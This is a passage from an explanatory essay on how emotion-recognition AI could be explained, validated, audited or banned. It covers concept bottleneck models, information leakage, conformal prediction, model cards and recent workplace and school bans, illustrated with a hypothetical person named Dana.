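| IEMOCAP: acted conversations | 75.0 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| MELD: television dialogue | 38.5 | 41.1 | 2.6 |

The loss is largest when only the voice carries the emotion, probably because five levels each for pitch and loudness leave out much of what a listener hears. The loss is small on MELD, but neither version did well there.

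Zhang and Hain also removed one concept at a time. Without speech rate, 48% of the CREMA-D recordings that the models had called neutral became "disgust". This is useful to know because neutral recordings in CREMA-D are fast and disgusted ones slow, which may not be true of Dana's speech. In MELD, removing loudness changed 7% of "happy" labels to neutral while the overall score barely moved, so an average can hide a change that matters to one person. But the second stage is still a language model, so users can test how it combines the concepts but can't read the calculation.

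Concept-based classifiers have done better at detecting depression. In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) used an audio model to rate voices from 1 to 5 on qualities such as tempo and pitch variability, then trained a classifier on the ratings. On interviews with 116 people, 64 of them diagnosed with depression, the classifier was 86% accurate, compared with 84% for an earlier neural network, a difference of about three people.

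These labels were diagnoses, so the result is more relevant to a clinic than most emotion research. But it is unclear how far a therapist could trust the concepts. On clinical voice qualities such as roughness, the model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.52 on average. The best depression result used other concepts, about speaking behaviour, which the researchers do not report comparing with human ratings. The classifier combines 100 decision trees, so they needed SHAP to find out which concepts mattered. Slow, monotonous speech mattered most, and some people without depression spoke that way too.

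### Do people use the concepts?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested concept bottlenecks on 705 people. One group used cues such as time pressure to identify fraudulent emails, and another used features such as a striped chest to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on eight of every ten items.

With the sparrows, people were right 73% of the time on their own, 79% when they saw only the model's label, 82% when they also saw its concepts and 83% when they could edit those concepts. About a third of those who could edit never did. The rest were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label, although they may simply have been more careful.

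Editing the model's concepts didn't improve accuracy on the emails. But when the model was wrong, people who could see its concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. This is encouraging because earlier experiments often found that other kinds of explanation gave people little or no protection against wrong outputs.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be easy to identify objectively. "Paused for six seconds", which is more like a striped chest, meets that standard better than "sounds hopeless", which is more like an email cue. A concept bottleneck for Dana's therapist should therefore use pauses and leave the therapist to ask about hopelessness.

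### When information leaks past the concepts

A bottleneck can appear to rely on its concepts while using something else. Suppose the first stage gives "long pauses" a value of 0.91 when the speaker also has a trembling voice and 0.90 when she doesn't. The screen shows "long pauses: yes" in both cases, but the second stage can use the last digit as a code for trembling. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning the predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded a basketball team's name in the concept "young" to help predict "male".

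Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the predictions worse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for it in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels no longer carry any information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be getting that information some other way. The paper's own model design showed no sign of leakage, but an existing design that scores concepts on a continuous scale leaked strongly.

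A good leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero for leakage because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts. Dana's lawyer should therefore also ask whether changing a concept changes the tool's output.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding the concepts to a few levels and training the two stages separately, as Chen and Hirschberg did. Some designers instead try to recover accuracy by adding unnamed signals that bypass the concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can understand. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counters that relying on the concepts alone can substantially reduce accuracy. That may justify some leakage in a music app, but in court, the explanation Dana had to answer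 would leave out some of the reasons for the prediction.

A bottleneck that doesn't leak can still give bad reasons. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a bottleneck to copy an existing black box, and warns that the copy may reproduce the original's shortcuts. In its experiments, an automated agent named the concepts, and no human check was required. Before Dana's screen shows "tense jaw", someone should confirm that the feature responds to jaws.

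### Conformal prediction and saying "I don't know"

Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty by replacing a single label with a list. The developer chooses how often the list should contain the right label, say 90% of the time. In the basic version:

1. The developer sets aside recordings with known labels, for example 99 that the model didn't train on.
2. For each one, the software subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
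3. It sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off. In general, it takes number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of recordings and α is the acceptable error rate.
4. For a new recording, it does the same subtraction for every possible label and lists those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose Dana's recording gets 0.80 for distress, 0.12 for boredom and 0.08 for calm. The list contains only "distress". If the probabilities were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the list would contain all three labels, and the tool could decline to answer. *EmoRouter* (2026), an emotion recognition system, likewise treats a list with one label as confident and a longer one as ambiguous.

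The mathematical guarantee is:

P(the right label is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

It holds even if nobody understands the model, because a new recording from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, and so has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

The guarantee is an average, though. If a minority made up a fifth of the people, the lists could be right for 70% of them and 95% of everyone else, and still reach 90% overall. A list also counts as right if it includes the label in the data, so conformal prediction can't detect that annotators misread autistic students.

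It also assumes that new recordings resemble the old ones. Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, acknowledge that this assumption often fails when speakers or recording conditions change. They propose a version that keeps adjusting and report that its lists remained reliable on a different dataset. But the published algorithm compares each recording with only five others, which keeps its test value at 6 or below. Excluding an emotion at the 90% level would require a value of 10, so the algorithm would list every emotion every time, making its lists reliable but useless. It also needs the correct emotion label after each recording, which Dana's therapist wouldn't have.

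Even a sound method may abstain too often to be much help. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used electrical signals from the womb to predict premature birth. Its lists of possible answers contained the right one almost 90% of the time, but 72.7% of the lists contained both possible answers. Reporting that uncertainty would be better for Dana than giving an unjustified 0.80, but a school would still have to make sure that teachers didn't read "no answer" as "no problem".

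### Records and independent audits

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe a model's purpose and how well it works for different groups. For emotion AI, a useful card would also list who supplied the labels, what the people in the recordings were doing and which claims nobody has tested. A separate log for each score could record the software version, the threshold and who saw the result. Without one, Dana's lawyer might be testing a newer model than the one that scored her.

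Records such as model cards can only report tests that somebody has done. *From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) found no mental health dataset designed to test explanations for clinical accuracy, usefulness, fairness across groups and stability over time all at once. A company could fill in every section of a model card and still have little evidence about whether its explanations help.

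Independent auditors can find problems that a company missed or didn't publish. Lauren Rhue of the University of Maryland tested emotion recognition in three commercial services and found significant racial bias, according to Biometric Update's *Facial analysis still biased, press still confusing it with facial recognition*. An auditor can run such a test by submitting photos, without seeing the code. But the auditor also needs good labels, and the AAVE study suggests that these should come from people who know how the group being tested expresses itself.

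Ordinary users can also help auditors decide which mistakes to count. In Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues' (2024) *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, people lived with an emotion AI device for about a week and then described patterns in its mistakes. Such interviews can't provide an error rate.

An audit can also examine the official reasons for a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) translated California's food-benefit rules into logic and used software to check whether an agency's explanation could justify its decision. In one case, the software accepted the agency's explanation that it had ended someone's benefits because their income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit. The software was correct in about 98% of tests on 50 cases and 50 copies with the decision reversed, although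 a reversed decision is an easy contradiction to spot.

This approach works because the law sets an income limit. No law sets a distress score at which a defendant counts as remorseful, so such software has no rule to check Dana's score of 0.80 against.

### Better explanations, validation or a ban

People who want better explanations assume that the inference is sound and that users will judge it better once they understand it. Kandala and colleagues want a language model to turn the output of tools such as SHAP into a clinical narrative, with evidence from guidelines and the patient's history. Clinicians would probably like these narratives, as they liked CHiRPE's. But a fluent narrative can't correct an unfaithful attribution or an invalid label, and it can add new mistakes, as some of CHiRPE's did. The strongest evidence that better explanations help comes from those that people can check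 for themselves, such as a timestamped pause.

People who favour validation and human oversight assume that there is a correct answer to test against and that the overseer can recognise mistakes. The first assumption is reasonable for a tool that predicts a clinical diagnosis, and if the tool works, a detailed explanation may matter less. A tool that infers remorse has no such answer to be tested against. As for the second assumption, overseers in the chest X-ray experiment struggled to recognise the mistakes of biased models. School staff could catch mistakes more easily by following up each flag with a conversation, as long as they had time for all the false ones.

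Supporters of a ban assume that some uses are too harmful or too unreliable for safeguards to fix. The EU bans most emotion inference at work and in education, and Illinois bans it for most licensed therapists. California will ban employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer an individual's emotional state, with exemptions for some industries, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *IA et émotions au travail* (2026) reports that the ban starts on 1 January 2027 and carries a penalty of $500 per violation.

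Emotion recognition could be banned for reasons other than inaccuracy. In her thesis *Emotional privacy* (2026), the philosopher Alexandra Prégent imagines harms it could cause even if it made no mistakes. In one scenario, described by the Ukrainian news site KV in *ИИ распознавание эмоций*, a system correctly detects that a surgeon is upset before an operation. The surgeon is upset about a divorce and worried about a child, but the hospital takes the surgeon off the operation, and the surgeon has to reveal private matters to an employer. Validating the system's accuracy can't answer this objection, because the harm follows from a correct detection.

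The objection is stronger in a classroom or a courtroom, where Dana can't easily leave, than in therapy, where she has chosen to talk about her feelings. A broad ban could also stop therapists from using a depression screen that proved helpful. Chen and Hirschberg's results are a reason to keep studying such tools. Bans are also hard to define. A company could remove the word "distress", report only "long pauses and lowered brow", and leave the teacher to make the same inference. That would be an improvement if the teacher then asked Dana what was wrong, but a ban on emotion labels couldn't ensure that he did.
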